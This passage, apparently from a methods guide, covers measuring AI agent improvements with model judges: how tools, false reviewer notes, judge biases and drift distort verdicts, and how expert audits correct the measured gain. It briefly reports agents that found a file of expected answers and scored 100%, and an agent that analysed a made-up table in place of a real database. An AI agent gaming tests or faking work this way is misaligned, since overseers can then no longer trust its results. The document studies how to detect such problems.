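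However, the judge compared only a few customers with the original data. If 10 of the 200 records had contained a wrong email address, a random sample of three would have missed all 10 about 86% of the time. A single query could have compared every record. Developers should therefore keep the list of checks along with the verdict, because "verified with tools" can mean anything from a full comparison to a check of three records.

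### How much tools help

In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues introduced the idea of a judge that uses tools to check the work. They had three coding systems attempt 55 AI-development tasks with 365 requirements in total. Three experts spent about 58 hours judging the results and another 28.5 hours settling their disagreements. The agent judge matched the experts' consensus about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for a plain model judge, and took about 98% less time and money than the experts.

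The experts found that the three systems met 22% to 45% of the requirements, ignoring dependencies between requirements. A judge that marked every requirement as unmet would have agreed with the experts 55% to 78% of the time, depending on the system, so the model judge's 70% agreement looks poor. The agent judge did much better. Pairs of experts had disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of their initial verdicts.

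*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 516 runs on 155 tasks that involve web research, files, databases and office software. To let a judge inspect the result of a file, database or office task, the researchers replayed the agent's actions in a fresh environment. This table gives the error rates for one judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, with and without tools.

| Type of task | True-pass rate without tools | True-pass rate with tools | False-pass rate without tools | False-pass rate with tools |
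|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 89% | 94% | 70% | 57% |
| Files | 70% | 91% | 50% | 49% |
| Web research, deep | 51% | 83% | 21% | 36% |
| Web research, broad | 70% | 83% | 44% | 41% |
| PowerPoint | 46% | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| Word | 75% | 83% | 39% | 28% |
| Excel | 72% | 79% | 33% | 19% |

Tools helped this judge recognise successes more than they helped it catch failures. Even with tools, it passed about half of the failed file runs and more than half of the failed database runs, although the evidence was available. On deep web research, its false-pass rate rose by 15 points. A judge like this would be a poor safeguard against false gains.

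Shi and colleagues mainly report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true-pass rate, on a scale from 0 to 100. Tools raised DeepSeek's average from 64.5 to 77.3 and GPT-5 mini's from 59.0 to 72.4. But F1 favors lenient judges. The published error rates imply that 58 of the 129 file runs succeeded, so a judge that passed every run without reading any would score 62. Without tools, both judges scored about 60 on those runs.

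The model also mattered as much as the tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with them. In a smaller test of four other judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for judging file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7 when it had tools. You et al. compared five agent judges on preference tests and also found uneven gains. Newer models may do better, but developers can't assume that adding tools will improve their judge.

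The judges' errors rarely came from failing to check the work. About 7% of DeepSeek's errors on file tasks came from a missing or wrong tool call, 56% from misreading what a tool returned, and 37% from drawing the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. In one task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder. The judge found that the agent had left one copy of each in place and recognised that the instructions could rule this out, but passed the run because the agent's reading was "defensible". A written rule on duplicates would have helped more than another tool.

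One listed failure may not have been the judge's fault. The judge concluded that a required file was missing, but the system recorded a pass. Developers can catch such errors by comparing a sample of recorded verdicts with the judge's final reasoning.

### Looking behind the screen

Agents that click and type leave a trail of screenshots, but the screen may not show whether a file was saved or a setting changed. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a judge that starts with cheap evidence and looks further only when it needs to:

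1. It reads a summary of the agent's actions and looks at the final screenshot. If these settle the matter, it stops.
2. If not, it opens earlier screenshots that might show the missing evidence.
3. If doubt remains, it inspects the computer itself by running commands, running short programs or operating the screen.

The summary keeps the agent's actions and observations but leaves out its plans, so the judge reads less of the agent's own argument.

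The judge used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and assessed runs by two agents on 361 desktop tasks. It agreed with human labels on about 93% of each agent's runs. The best judges that used the same model but only read the runs agreed with human labels on 85% of one agent's runs and 87% of the other's.

The judge that Cui and colleagues tested used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their reported precision, true-pass rate and accuracy imply that it passed about 11% of the failed runs by an agent using the same model, but only 5% of those by a weaker agent. This gap is not visible from accuracy alone, which was 93% for both agents. The difference could reflect self-preference, or the stronger agent's failures may have been harder to spot.

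Cui and colleagues also used the judge's verdicts as the reward for training the weaker agent. The agent's success rate rose from 22.4% to 34.3%, compared with 30.5% when the reward came from the best rival judge. Scripts measured the final success rates, so the gain can't just come from the agent learning to get favorable verdicts from the judge.

### A false note from an expert

An agent judge's prompt often includes more than the task and the run, such as a reviewer's comment or the result of a cheaper first check. Brown and colleagues tested what happens when this extra information is wrong.

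The four judges were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Three of the five datasets came from AJ-Bench and covered databases, files and deep web research. The others were Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified. The datasets' own checks supplied the reference labels.

In the control condition, each judge assessed a run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added one sentence to the judge's instructions, claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict, and had the judge assess the run three more times. They gave no reason or evidence for the expert's verdict, and the judge had the same tools as before.

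A harmful flip is a correct verdict that became wrong after the researchers added the note, and a helpful flip is a wrong verdict that became correct.

| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Harmful flips | Accuracy if only correct verdicts get an opposing note | Accuracy if every verdict gets an opposing note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 66.8% | 75.1% |
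| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 50.5% | 62.8% |

The judge that was most accurate without a note became the least accurate when the notes opposed only its correct verdicts. The paper reports a headline figure of up to 40% of correct verdicts overturned by a note, which matches the average of Opus 4.7's rates on the five datasets. Some rates for a single judge on a single dataset were higher. For example, Qwen3-235B reversed 36 of its 47 correct verdicts (77%) on database tasks.

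Some of these flips probably had nothing to do with the note, since judges sometimes give different verdicts on identical material. Taking a majority of three reduces this noise but doesn't eliminate it, and a second set of runs without a note would have shown how much remained. Chance is unlikely to explain a rate of 38%, but it matters more for another result, in which a casual remark by someone who had only skimmed the run overturned 8% of correct verdicts.

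Brown and colleagues suggest that notes may influence judges less when the work is easier to verify, but they did not measure this, and their counts don't fit the idea well. Across the four judges, the harmful flip rate was about 22% on SWE-bench Verified, which has executable tests, and 21% on web research, where evidence can be hard to reach. It was highest on database tasks, at 48%, even though a judge can query a database directly.

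### How the judges went wrong

In the migration example, the judge that saw the false note ran much the same checks and found the same 200 rows. It wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, then failed the run because the expert had reported a failure. Brown and colleagues call this over-trust. It accounted for 67% of the Sonnet 4.6 judge's harmful flips and 75% of the Opus judge's.

In other flips, the judge hallucinated a fact or a requirement. In one case, an agent had sorted nine files correctly. The judge confirmed this, then wrongly decided that the agent had worked in a backup folder instead of the real one.

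Judges with tools can still fail by investigating too little. One agent had to analyse a company database with about 300,000 employees but made up a table of 12 and analysed that instead. Without a note that the work was complete, the judge counted the real records and gave the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With the note, it looked no further than the invented table and gave the work 95.

A panel of three models assigned each flip to one of these modes. To check the panel, three people independently labelled 97 flips. Their majority labels were 73% over-trust, 18% under-investigation and 9% hallucination. The panel matched these labels on 74% of the flips but reported hallucination too often, 26 times compared with 9 in the human labels. Opus 4.7 alone did slightly better than the panel, because the two weaker models sometimes outvoted it.

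Harmful flips by the Claude judges were more common in evaluations that took more turns, while the two open-weight judges showed the opposite pattern. This doesn't prove that extra checking causes deference, since difficult or ambiguous runs may lead to both. But it doesn't support simply telling a judge to investigate more.

The wording of a note mattered too. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 looked at failed runs and marked which of seven or nine types of error each contained. Brown and colleagues measured the share of unmarked types that a note caused it to mark. Notes asserting that the errors were present caused it to mark 46% to 65% of them, depending on the phrasing, while notes asking it to check for the errors caused it to mark 22% to 24%. Confident notes had more effect than hesitant ones, and a domain expert's opinion had about twice the effect of a previous model judge's (80% compared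 with 38%).

### The pull towards failure

On four of the five datasets, notes claiming failure overturned correct verdicts more often than notes claiming success.

| Dataset | Correct passes changed to fails | Correct fails changed to passes |
|---|---|---|
| Database tasks | 61% | 34% |
| File tasks | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 21% | 36% |

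Brown and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the reversal on SWE-bench Verified, but tested neither. The models may have seen this popular benchmark during training, or the agents' own passing tests may have made success easier to believe.

In a before-and-after study, wrong failure notes lower the judge's true-pass rate, and wrong success notes raise its false-pass rate. Suppose the shop's two agents each succeed on 80 of 200 tasks, and without notes the judge passes 90 runs by each, or 45%. A first check then adds wrong notes that favour the new agent. It marks 20 of the old agent's successes as failures and 20 of the new agent's failures as successes, all on runs the judge would otherwise have graded correctly. If the judge accepts half of the wrong failure notes and a fifth of the wrong success notes, close to the rates for file tasks, it will pass 80 of the old agent's runs and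 94 of the new agent's. The developers will see a gain of seven points, even though both agents succeed equally often.

A judge with tools therefore still needs to be blinded. Developers should hide earlier verdicts, reviewers' comments and triage labels from an agent judge, just as they would from a person. Because a judge that can open files may find an old score in a log or a reviewer's comment in the code, developers need to mask the whole workspace as well as the transcript.

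### Hiding notes or learning to weigh them

Brown and colleagues disagree with this advice. They argue for "calibration, not censorship", meaning that a judge should see earlier opinions but accept them only when its own evidence supports them. Their main reason is that notes sometimes help. In one case, a website blocked the judge from seeing a film director's list of favourites. Without a note, the judge assumed the agent's claim about the list was true. With a note that the work was incomplete, the judge found an archived copy and saw that the film the agent had named wasn't on the list.

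About a third of the helpful flips came from better checks like this one. In another 29%, the judge followed a note that happened to be right. In the rest, it reinterpreted evidence it already had.

The researchers tried four ways to keep the benefit without the harm, using Sonnet 4.6.

| Change to the judging process | Harmful flips before | Harmful flips after | Helpful flips before | Helpful flips after |
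|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line warning that earlier reviews may be wrong | 18% | 5% | 30% | 12% |
| Cite evidence for every requirement | 18% | 16% | 30% | 19% |
| Written guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | 18% | 8% | 30% | 13% |
| Second pass that reviews each "fail" verdict | 18% | 16% | 30% | 29% |

The starting rate of 18% is higher than the 11% from the full counts for the same judge, so the two figures must use different samples or weights. Brown and colleagues also warn that the first and third methods may work less well elsewhere, because they wrote both knowing what kind of note the judge would see.

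The warning removed a larger share of the harmful flips than of the helpful ones, and more verdicts were correct than wrong to begin with. Suppose a judge without notes is right about 300 of 400 runs, and every verdict then gets an opposing note. At the rates in the table, the judge would lose 54 correct verdicts and gain 30, leaving 276. With the warning, it would lose 15 and gain 12, leaving 297, which is still fewer than the 300 it would have if the developers removed the notes.

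That comparison understates how useful notes are, because real notes often agree with the judge or correct it. Suppose every run has a note, the notes' errors are unrelated to the judge's, and only opposing notes change verdicts. With the same flip rates and no warning, the notes would improve overall accuracy if more than about 64% of them were right. This supports calibration when the aim is to get the most individual verdicts right, such as when deciding which orders a person should check.

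Mostly accurate notes can still distort a comparison if their mistakes favour one agent. Developers who want the benefit of notes could have the judge record a blinded verdict first and use that verdict to measure the gain. The judge could then read the notes, and a person or script could settle any verdict the judge changed.

They could also turn a useful comment into a question. The judge would have to report the current address on order 8840 instead of reading that the order still has the old one. It should answer the same question for every run of that task by either agent. The results on wording suggest this would reduce the bias but not remove it.

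### When the rubric contains the answers

Agent judges can closely match experts when a rubric leaves little to interpret. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 professional tasks that involve drawings, scans, charts and maps. Most tasks require a finished file, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The tasks have an average of 71 criteria, each stating the expected value or property.

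The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, works in a separate environment without web access. It gets the task, the rubric, the finished files and the agent's final response. It can view the pages as images and inspect the formulas in a spreadsheet, but it isn't given the agent's steps or the original input files.

Three experts graded the same criteria as the judge on 50 tasks, without knowing which model had produced the work. The judge agreed with them on 96.2% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.91. The experts agreed with one another 99.8% of the time, far more than the graders of web and phone runs did. The experts also saw the input files and the judge did not, so the rubrics must have contained nearly everything needed for grading.

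Writing such a rubric took an expert three to eight hours per task, including the time spent gathering the files and solving the task. The agreement study covered only the more important criteria, and the researchers removed some repetitive passes from high-scoring work.

Agreement on individual criteria doesn't guarantee agreement on whole tasks. If a judge were right about each of 71 criteria 96.2% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 71 right on only about 6% of tasks. Singh and colleagues score the weighted share of criteria met, which is much less sensitive to a single mistake. A pass/fail study should limit its rubric to the few conditions that decide success.

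### Judges that change what they inspect

An agent judge can alter the evidence while checking it. Suppose a judge saves the new address to order 8840 to test whether the order is still locked. The save works, and the order is now correct. A second judge that inspects the same database will find the right address and pass the run.

Cui and colleagues tested a version of their judge that could not change key evidence, for example by writing files or altering settings. Several evaluations could then use one environment without a reset, and taking a majority vote across them made the verdicts more accurate. Repeated evaluations also improved the unrestricted judge, so most checks probably don't need to change anything. Enforcing read-only access with database permissions is safer than asking the judge to be careful.

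If a check has to change the final state, each judge should get its own copy. Cui and colleagues note that copying the state by saving a whole virtual machine takes time and storage, while recreating it by replaying the agent's actions may not produce the same result twice. Replays of longer runs have more chances to go wrong, so a trained agent that takes more steps could lose successes to replay errors. Developers should confirm that each copy matches the original before anyone grades it.

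Agent judges also take more time and money than judges that only read the run. The agent judge built by Cui and colleagues averaged about 17 steps per desktop run by the stronger agent. It viewed about 12 screenshots and wrote 1,218 tokens, compared with 14 screenshots and 832 tokens for a judge that only read the run. On two datasets, Brown and colleagues told judges to finish after 40 tool calls because some kept repeating checks and one got stuck for 23 minutes. Such a limit should be the same for both agents being compared, and developers should report how often the judge reaches it for each agent.

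### When a script is enough

If a database query can settle whether a run succeeded, a script is still the better choice, and an expert's note can't affect its result. An agent judge could help write the script, but a person should test it on known successes and failures, then use the same version for both agents.

Scripts were again too strict on the desktop tasks, passing 55.9% of one agent's runs and 22.4% of the other's. Cui and colleagues' figures imply that people passed about 65% and 30% of the same runs. The scripts understated both agents' success rates by 8 or 9 points, so the gap between the agents was nearly the same whether scripts or people did the grading.

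An agent judge is more useful for the parts of a task that a query can't check, such as whether a closing message is true or whether an unusual solution meets the customer's request. For the shop's agent, a script could check the two addresses and any unwanted changes, and a blinded agent judge could compare the closing message with the script's findings. The judge would need to see those findings but not the script's overall pass or fail result.

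## Auditing the verdicts and correcting the measured gain

Experts can check a sample of the verdicts from a human or model judge and use the errors they find to correct the measured gain. In the earlier example of a false gain, the judge passed 45% of the old agent's runs and 54% of the new agent's, although both agents succeeded on 40% of their tasks. An audit can recover the 40% success rate for both agents if it measures the judge's errors on each agent separately.

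### Drawing the sample

Suppose the shop's developers run each agent once on 2,000 tasks and have the judge grade all 4,000 runs. They sort the runs into four groups, the passes and the fails of each agent, and draw a random 10% of each group. Experts label the sampled runs under the written success rules, with both agents' runs masked and shuffled together. The experts don't see the judge's verdicts, and they can use evidence that the judge lacked, such as the database. The results below assume that the sample matches the full set exactly.

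| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Passes checked | 90 | 108 |
| Passes that really succeeded | 72 (80%) | 72 (66.7%) |
| Fails checked | 110 | 92 |
| Fails that really succeeded | 8 (7.3%) | 8 (8.7%) |

The sample has to be random, because runs picked for looking suspicious will contain more errors than the rest. Experts can check those too, but should leave them out of the calculation. The developers also have to freeze the judge's model and prompt before the audit. If they change either one afterwards, the audit no longer covers the judge they are using.

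Some teams check only the passes, because a false pass is the more embarrassing error, and so they miss any change in the true-pass rate. Such a change can also create a false gain, and teams can detect it only by auditing the fails.

### Working back to the true success rate

The measured pass rate is q = s·p + f·(1 − p), where p is the true success rate, s the true-pass rate and f the false-pass rate. Solving for p gives

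p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. In the audit above, the judge passed 72 of each agent's 80 real successes, so s is 0.90 for both. It passed 18 of the old agent's 120 failures and 36 of the new agent's 120, so f is 0.15 for the old agent and 0.30 for the new one.

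| | q | s | f | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 45% | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.30 / 0.75 = 40% |
| New agent | 54% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.24 / 0.60 = 40% |

The nine-point gain disappears.

Lee and colleagues also show that, without correction, a judge with s = 0.90 and f = 0.30 overstates success when the true rate is below 75% and understates it when the true rate is above 75%. In their simulations of such a judge, with 1,000 graded answers and 200 labelled ones, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The usual intervals around the raw pass rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where the two kinds of error cancelled.

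### The pooled-error trap

Using one estimate of the judge's errors for both agents reduces labeling costs, but here it increases the false gain from 9 points to 13. Pooling the 240 audited failures gives f = 54/240 = 0.225. The corrected rate is then (0.45 − 0.225)/0.675 = 33.3% for the old agent and (0.54 − 0.225)/0.675 = 46.7% for the new one.

This happens because, when both arms share s and f, the correction divides the measured gain by s − f. This is appropriate if the gain is real and a uniformly imperfect judge has shrunk it, but it enlarges a false gain. The result can also look very certain. With 2,000 runs per agent, the pooled correction gives a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 18 points for a gain that is actually zero.

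*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied this problem with simulations and real judges. In one simulation, two models differed by 5 points in true accuracy, and s − f was 0.30 for one and 0.60 for the other. The shared correction gave a result further from the truth than no correction.

He then had two judges grade two small models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The table gives s − f for each pairing of judge and model, where 1 means a perfect judge and 0 means one no better than chance.

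| Subject | Judge | Grading Gemma 3 12B | Grading Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so a family bias in the Gemma judge can't fully explain the gap. A shared correction there reversed the comparison, giving a confidently negative difference when the true one was positive. The two models were unrelated, so the study doesn't measure how much a judge's errors usually change when one agent is trained, but it does show that a judge can be acceptable on one arm and nearly useless on the other.

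Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each model and the difference between the two values. He warns that a difference close to zero is necessary but not sufficient for using the same correction for both models. For example, if training raises s from 0.80 to 0.90 and f from 0.10 to 0.20, s − f stays at 0.70, but the measured success rate rises from 38% to 48% even if the true rate stays at 40%. Developers should therefore compare s and f separately between the two models.

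### A simpler estimate from the same audit

The developers can skip s and f altogether. The true success rate is the share of runs that passed and deserved to, plus the share that failed but really succeeded:

p = q × (share of passes that are right) + (1 − q) × (share of fails that are wrong)

For the old agent this gives 0.45 × 80% + 0.55 × 7.3% = 36% + 4% = 40%. For the new agent it gives 0.54 × 66.7% + 0.46 × 8.7% = 36% + 4% = 40%.

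The simple estimate also works better with uneven samples. Suppose the experts check 100 passes and 100 fails from each agent, whatever the judge's pass rate. The simple estimate still gives 40% for both agents. Computing s and f directly from those 200 labels, without weighting the groups back to their real sizes, gives corrected rates of about 37% and 44%, which creates a new false gain of 7 points.

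The shares apply only to one agent and one set of tasks because, like precision, they change with the success rate as well as with the judge. Applying the old agent's 80% and 7.3% to the new agent's pass rate would give 46.5%. Lee and colleagues prefer the s-and-f formula because it stays valid when the success rate differs between the labelled runs and the rest, as long as the judge behaves the same way on both. In a before-and-after study, the judge may not behave the same way in both arms, so both methods need fresh labels from each arm and the formula loses most of its advantage.

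### How many runs to label

To estimate a false-pass rate near 0.30 to within five points, with 95% confidence, the experts need about

1.96² × 0.30 × 0.70 / 0.05² ≈ 320

runs that truly failed, in each arm. At a 40% success rate, that means labelling more than 530 randomly chosen runs per agent. And five points is not very precise. If the developers put f at 0.25 or 0.35 instead of 0.30, the new agent's corrected rate moves to about 45% or 35%.

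The original study of 200 tasks contained only 120 failures per agent, so it could not have reached that precision. If experts labelled all 200 runs per agent, they would know how each agent did on those tasks and have nothing left to correct. Auditing a judge makes sense when there are far more runs than experts can read.

Even then, the correction formula can give a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge and averaging the experts' labels. Lee and colleagues found that when s and 1 − f are equal, both have to be above about 0.85 for the corrected judge to be more precise, even with unlimited judge verdicts and a true success rate of 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons reached the required accuracy, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, GPT-4.1 mini reached it.

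### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels more efficiently. It starts from the judge's pass rate on all the runs and subtracts the judge's average error in a random audit. Among the new agent's 200 audited runs, the judge wrongly passed 36 and wrongly failed 8, a net excess of 28 passes, or 14 points. Subtracting this from the judge's 54% pass rate leaves 40%. For the old agent, the net excess is 10 passes, or 5 points, which lowers its pass rate from 45% to 40% as well.

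A refined version, PPI++, gives more weight to the judge's verdicts on all 2,000 runs when the judge is good. If the judge is useless, the weight falls to nearly zero and the estimate is close to the average of the experts' labels.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that plain prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the correction formula in large samples. For pass/fail verdicts, they found that the best-weighted version of prediction-powered inference is equivalent to an estimate built from the audited passes and fails. So the simple sum above is about as good as any more elaborate method.

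The difference is large in the shop's case. The margins below come from the two papers' variance formulas, with 2,000 runs and 200 audited runs per agent, and assume the two agents' results are independent.

| Method | 95% margin on the gain |
|---|---|
| Correction formula, with s and f for each agent | ±12 points |
| Experts' labels alone | ±10 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±9 points |
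| Audited passes and fails, or PPI++ | ±7 points |

All four methods would estimate a gain near zero, but none could rule out a real gain of 5 points. Narrowing the best method's estimate to ±5 points would take almost 500 audited runs per agent. Developers are very unlikely to prove a 3-point gain with a model judge and an afternoon of spot checks.

### Intervals that respect the tasks

Those margins assume 2,000 different tasks. Running 200 tasks ten times each would give the same number of runs but much less information, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

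A bootstrap handles this without a special formula. The developers draw tasks at random with replacement until they have as many as they started with, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. For each task drawn, they include all of both agents' runs, the judge's verdicts and any expert labels. They recalculate the corrected gain, repeat the process a few thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Keeping both agents' runs together also cancels out the difficulty of each task, which can make the interval narrower than the margins above. Fiedler resamples paired items in the same way. When the labelled examples come from a separate set, he resamples those as well, because the judge's error rates are also estimates.

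The bootstrap accounts only for chance in the choice of tasks and labels. Its interval can look precise even if pooling the correction has biased the estimated gain or the experts' labels are wrong.

### Limiting a bias without labels

Some methods try to make the judge's scores safer instead of estimating the truth. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, start by measuring how far a judge's scores move when someone changes a feature that shouldn't matter, such as formatting. They then pull all the scores towards a central value and add random noise. The result comes with a guarantee that a change of the measured kind will shift the reported scores by more than a chosen amount, τ, with probability at most δ:

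Pr[‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ] ≤ δ

D is the batch of work being judged, D′ is the same batch with one item altered, and M gives the adjusted scores. With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the adjusted scores of four judges correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

The method is attractive because it needs no expert labels, but its guarantee is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The guarantee covers one fixed batch and the kinds of change that the researchers measured, along with any others whose effects are no larger. It compares the judge's verdicts with those the same judge would have given without the bias, and Feuer and colleagues make clear that these unbiased verdicts may still be wrong. Under their theorem, the guarantee also holds with almost no noise, so most of the protection seems to come from moving the scores closer together.

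That sort of compression shrinks true gains as well as false ones. If it halves the distance between scores, a gain of 9 points becomes 4.5 whether or not it is real. The method could stop formatting from changing the result of a close comparison between the shop's agents, but it wouldn't show that both succeed 40% of the time.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) takes an approach closer to the audit. It treats each bias as miscalibration within a group, such as long answers or answers from the judge's own family, and adjusts the verdicts until the average error in every group is below a small threshold, α. For a before-and-after study, the groups should include the two arms. Errors in opposite directions could still produce a false gain of up to 2α, or 6 points if the threshold is 3 points per arm.

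### Testing the judge on fresh cases

Developers often improve a judge by comparing its verdicts with experts' and rewriting its prompt until the two agree. That agreement is weak evidence of how the judge will do on other cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. After its prompt was tuned on 15 directories, the judge gave the exact reference score on 80% of them. With the same prompt, it did so on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

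If the 15 were part of the 54, as the paper's description suggests, the judge matched 12 of the 15 (80%) and 16 of the other 39 (41%). Some of the drop may come from the labels, because senior engineers scored only the 15. A model tuned to imitate the engineers scored the other 39, and Wahi acknowledges that his paper warns against this practice.

The later results warrant the same caution. Four rounds of rewriting the rubric brought no improvement, but asking the judge for its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a difference of five directories. The change is easy to make and worth trying, but someone should confirm it on cases that weren't used to choose it.

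The shop therefore needs three separate sets of labelled runs, or at least two. One set is for tuning the judge, and another is kept unused until the final audit. The audit runs must come from the agents being compared, because training can change the failures that the judge has to grade.

Wahi also suggests planting a few "canary" cases whose expected answer no honest agent could produce. He discovered their value by accident, when some agents found a file of expected answers and scored 100% on a set of 47 contract tasks, including one whose expected answer mistakenly flagged a full stop as a serious violation. Without access to the file, the same agent setup scored 68.1%. An expert reading one of the copied answers might have seen nothing wrong with it.

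### Severity and drift

The judges in *K-Bench* differ in severity about as much as other judges do. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven current models marked real student projects that teaching assistants had already marked. This table shows the average difference, out of 100 points, between each model's total and the teaching assistants' total.

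| Grader | Average difference | Correlation with assistants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −40.9 | 0.70 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −26.9 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −21.3 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.3 | 0.46 |

Six of the models marked all 56 projects, and Haiku marked 50. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash differ by 38 points and the two Claude models by 35, so using models from one developer does not prevent large differences.

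The assistants aren't necessarily right. They may have been generous to students, and the models worked from a slightly different rubric. But the table shows the risk of choosing a judge by its average mark. Haiku's average was closest to the assistants', yet it was the worst at telling good projects from bad. Its marks differed from theirs by 14 points on a typical project, but some were too high and others too low, so the differences largely cancelled out in the average.

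The same spread appears in other tests. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports that on 1,000 items from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot answers, Claude models gave scores below the reference on every quality, while some small models gave scores well above it.

Developers should grade both arms with the same judge, at the same time, with the same prompt. They should not compare last year's saved score for the old agent with this year's score for the new one, because the company behind the judge may have updated the model under the same name. If the old runs still exist, they can grade them again alongside the new ones. They can also keep a fixed set of labelled runs and have the judge grade it every few weeks to see whether the judge's error rates have changed.

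Random variation matters less, but it limits how small a change the grades can detect. When the same model marked the same final project three times, its scores differed by almost 4 points on average, and about half of the changes between the last two drafts were smaller than the grader's own variation. Averaging over many runs reduces this noise, but it doesn't correct for graders' severity or for faults they don't penalise. When Alexander typed a false headline result into a project that the graders had scored at 95% on average, the average fell only to 92%.

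### Deciding in advance when not to claim a gain

An audit is easier to believe if the developers said beforehand what result would make them drop the claim. In *ValueBlindBench*, Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) fixed their rules for dropping a claim before three model judges scored the reasons that trading agents gave for their decisions. They based the rules on a version of kappa that counts near misses on a 5-point scale as partial agreement.

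| Average kappa between judges | What the researchers could report |
|---|---|
| 0.4 or more | A ranking of the agents |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | A finding about the judges, but no ranking |
| Below 0.2 | No ranking, only an account of what went wrong |

Kappa for the overall scores was 0.72, so the researchers could publish a ranking. Kappa was only 0.20 for whether the agent had respected its investment limits, so the rules barred any claim about which agent did this best. The researchers also recalculated the ranking leaving out one judge at a time. The lower places depended on which judges were on the panel, so they reported those agents as tied.

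The same study shows that an agreement gate can miss a bias the judges share. The researchers planted 50 answers that were correct but very short, and the panel scored them 2.81 points lower than ordinary answers on the 5-point scale. The judges had easily passed the gate despite this strong shared bias against short answers. An agreement gate therefore also needs test cases with known answers.

Before grading, the shop's developers could write down that they will claim a gain only if the 95% interval for the audited gain excludes zero, s − f is at least 0.5 for both agents, and the experts' own kappa is above 0.6 in each arm. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement, but nobody should pick them after seeing which ones the new agent would pass.

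### What a study should report

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a reporting checklist for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts. It asks who the human graders were and how well they agreed, which model did any automatic grading, whether anyone compared that model with people, how many runs there were, and what result would have overturned the conclusion. Most of it carries over to agents. But the checklist is for reports on a single model, and a model judge that agrees well with people overall can still favour one arm. A claim that training helped needs more:

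- the success rules, including the treatment of timeouts, blocked tasks and cheating, and when the developers fixed them
- the judge's exact version, prompt and tools, what it could read, and its relation to either agent or to the training reward
- what the developers masked, and how well people could still guess the arm
- the number of tasks, runs per task and excluded runs in each arm
- how the developers drew the audit sample, who labelled it, and the experts' agreement before any discussion
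- the measured pass rate, true-pass rate and false-pass rate for each arm, with the number of labelled runs behind them
- the measured gain and the corrected gain side by side, with an interval that resamples whole tasks

If there is room for only one of these, it should be the false-pass rate in each arm.

### Signs that a gain may come from grading

Readers rarely get all of this information, but several signs should make them suspicious of a reported gain. The gain may shrink under a judge unrelated to the one that supplied the training reward, or it may appear in the judge's verdicts but not when a script checks the final state. The old agent's score may come from an earlier report. The paper may give only one accuracy figure for the judge, measured on someone else's data, or it may correct both agents' scores with the same error rates. The new agent's runs may be much longer or end more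 confidently, with no sign that anyone tested whether length or confidence sways the judge. If experts checked some passes, they may have confirmed a smaller share of the new agent's than of the old agent's, as in the fall from 80% to 66.7% above.

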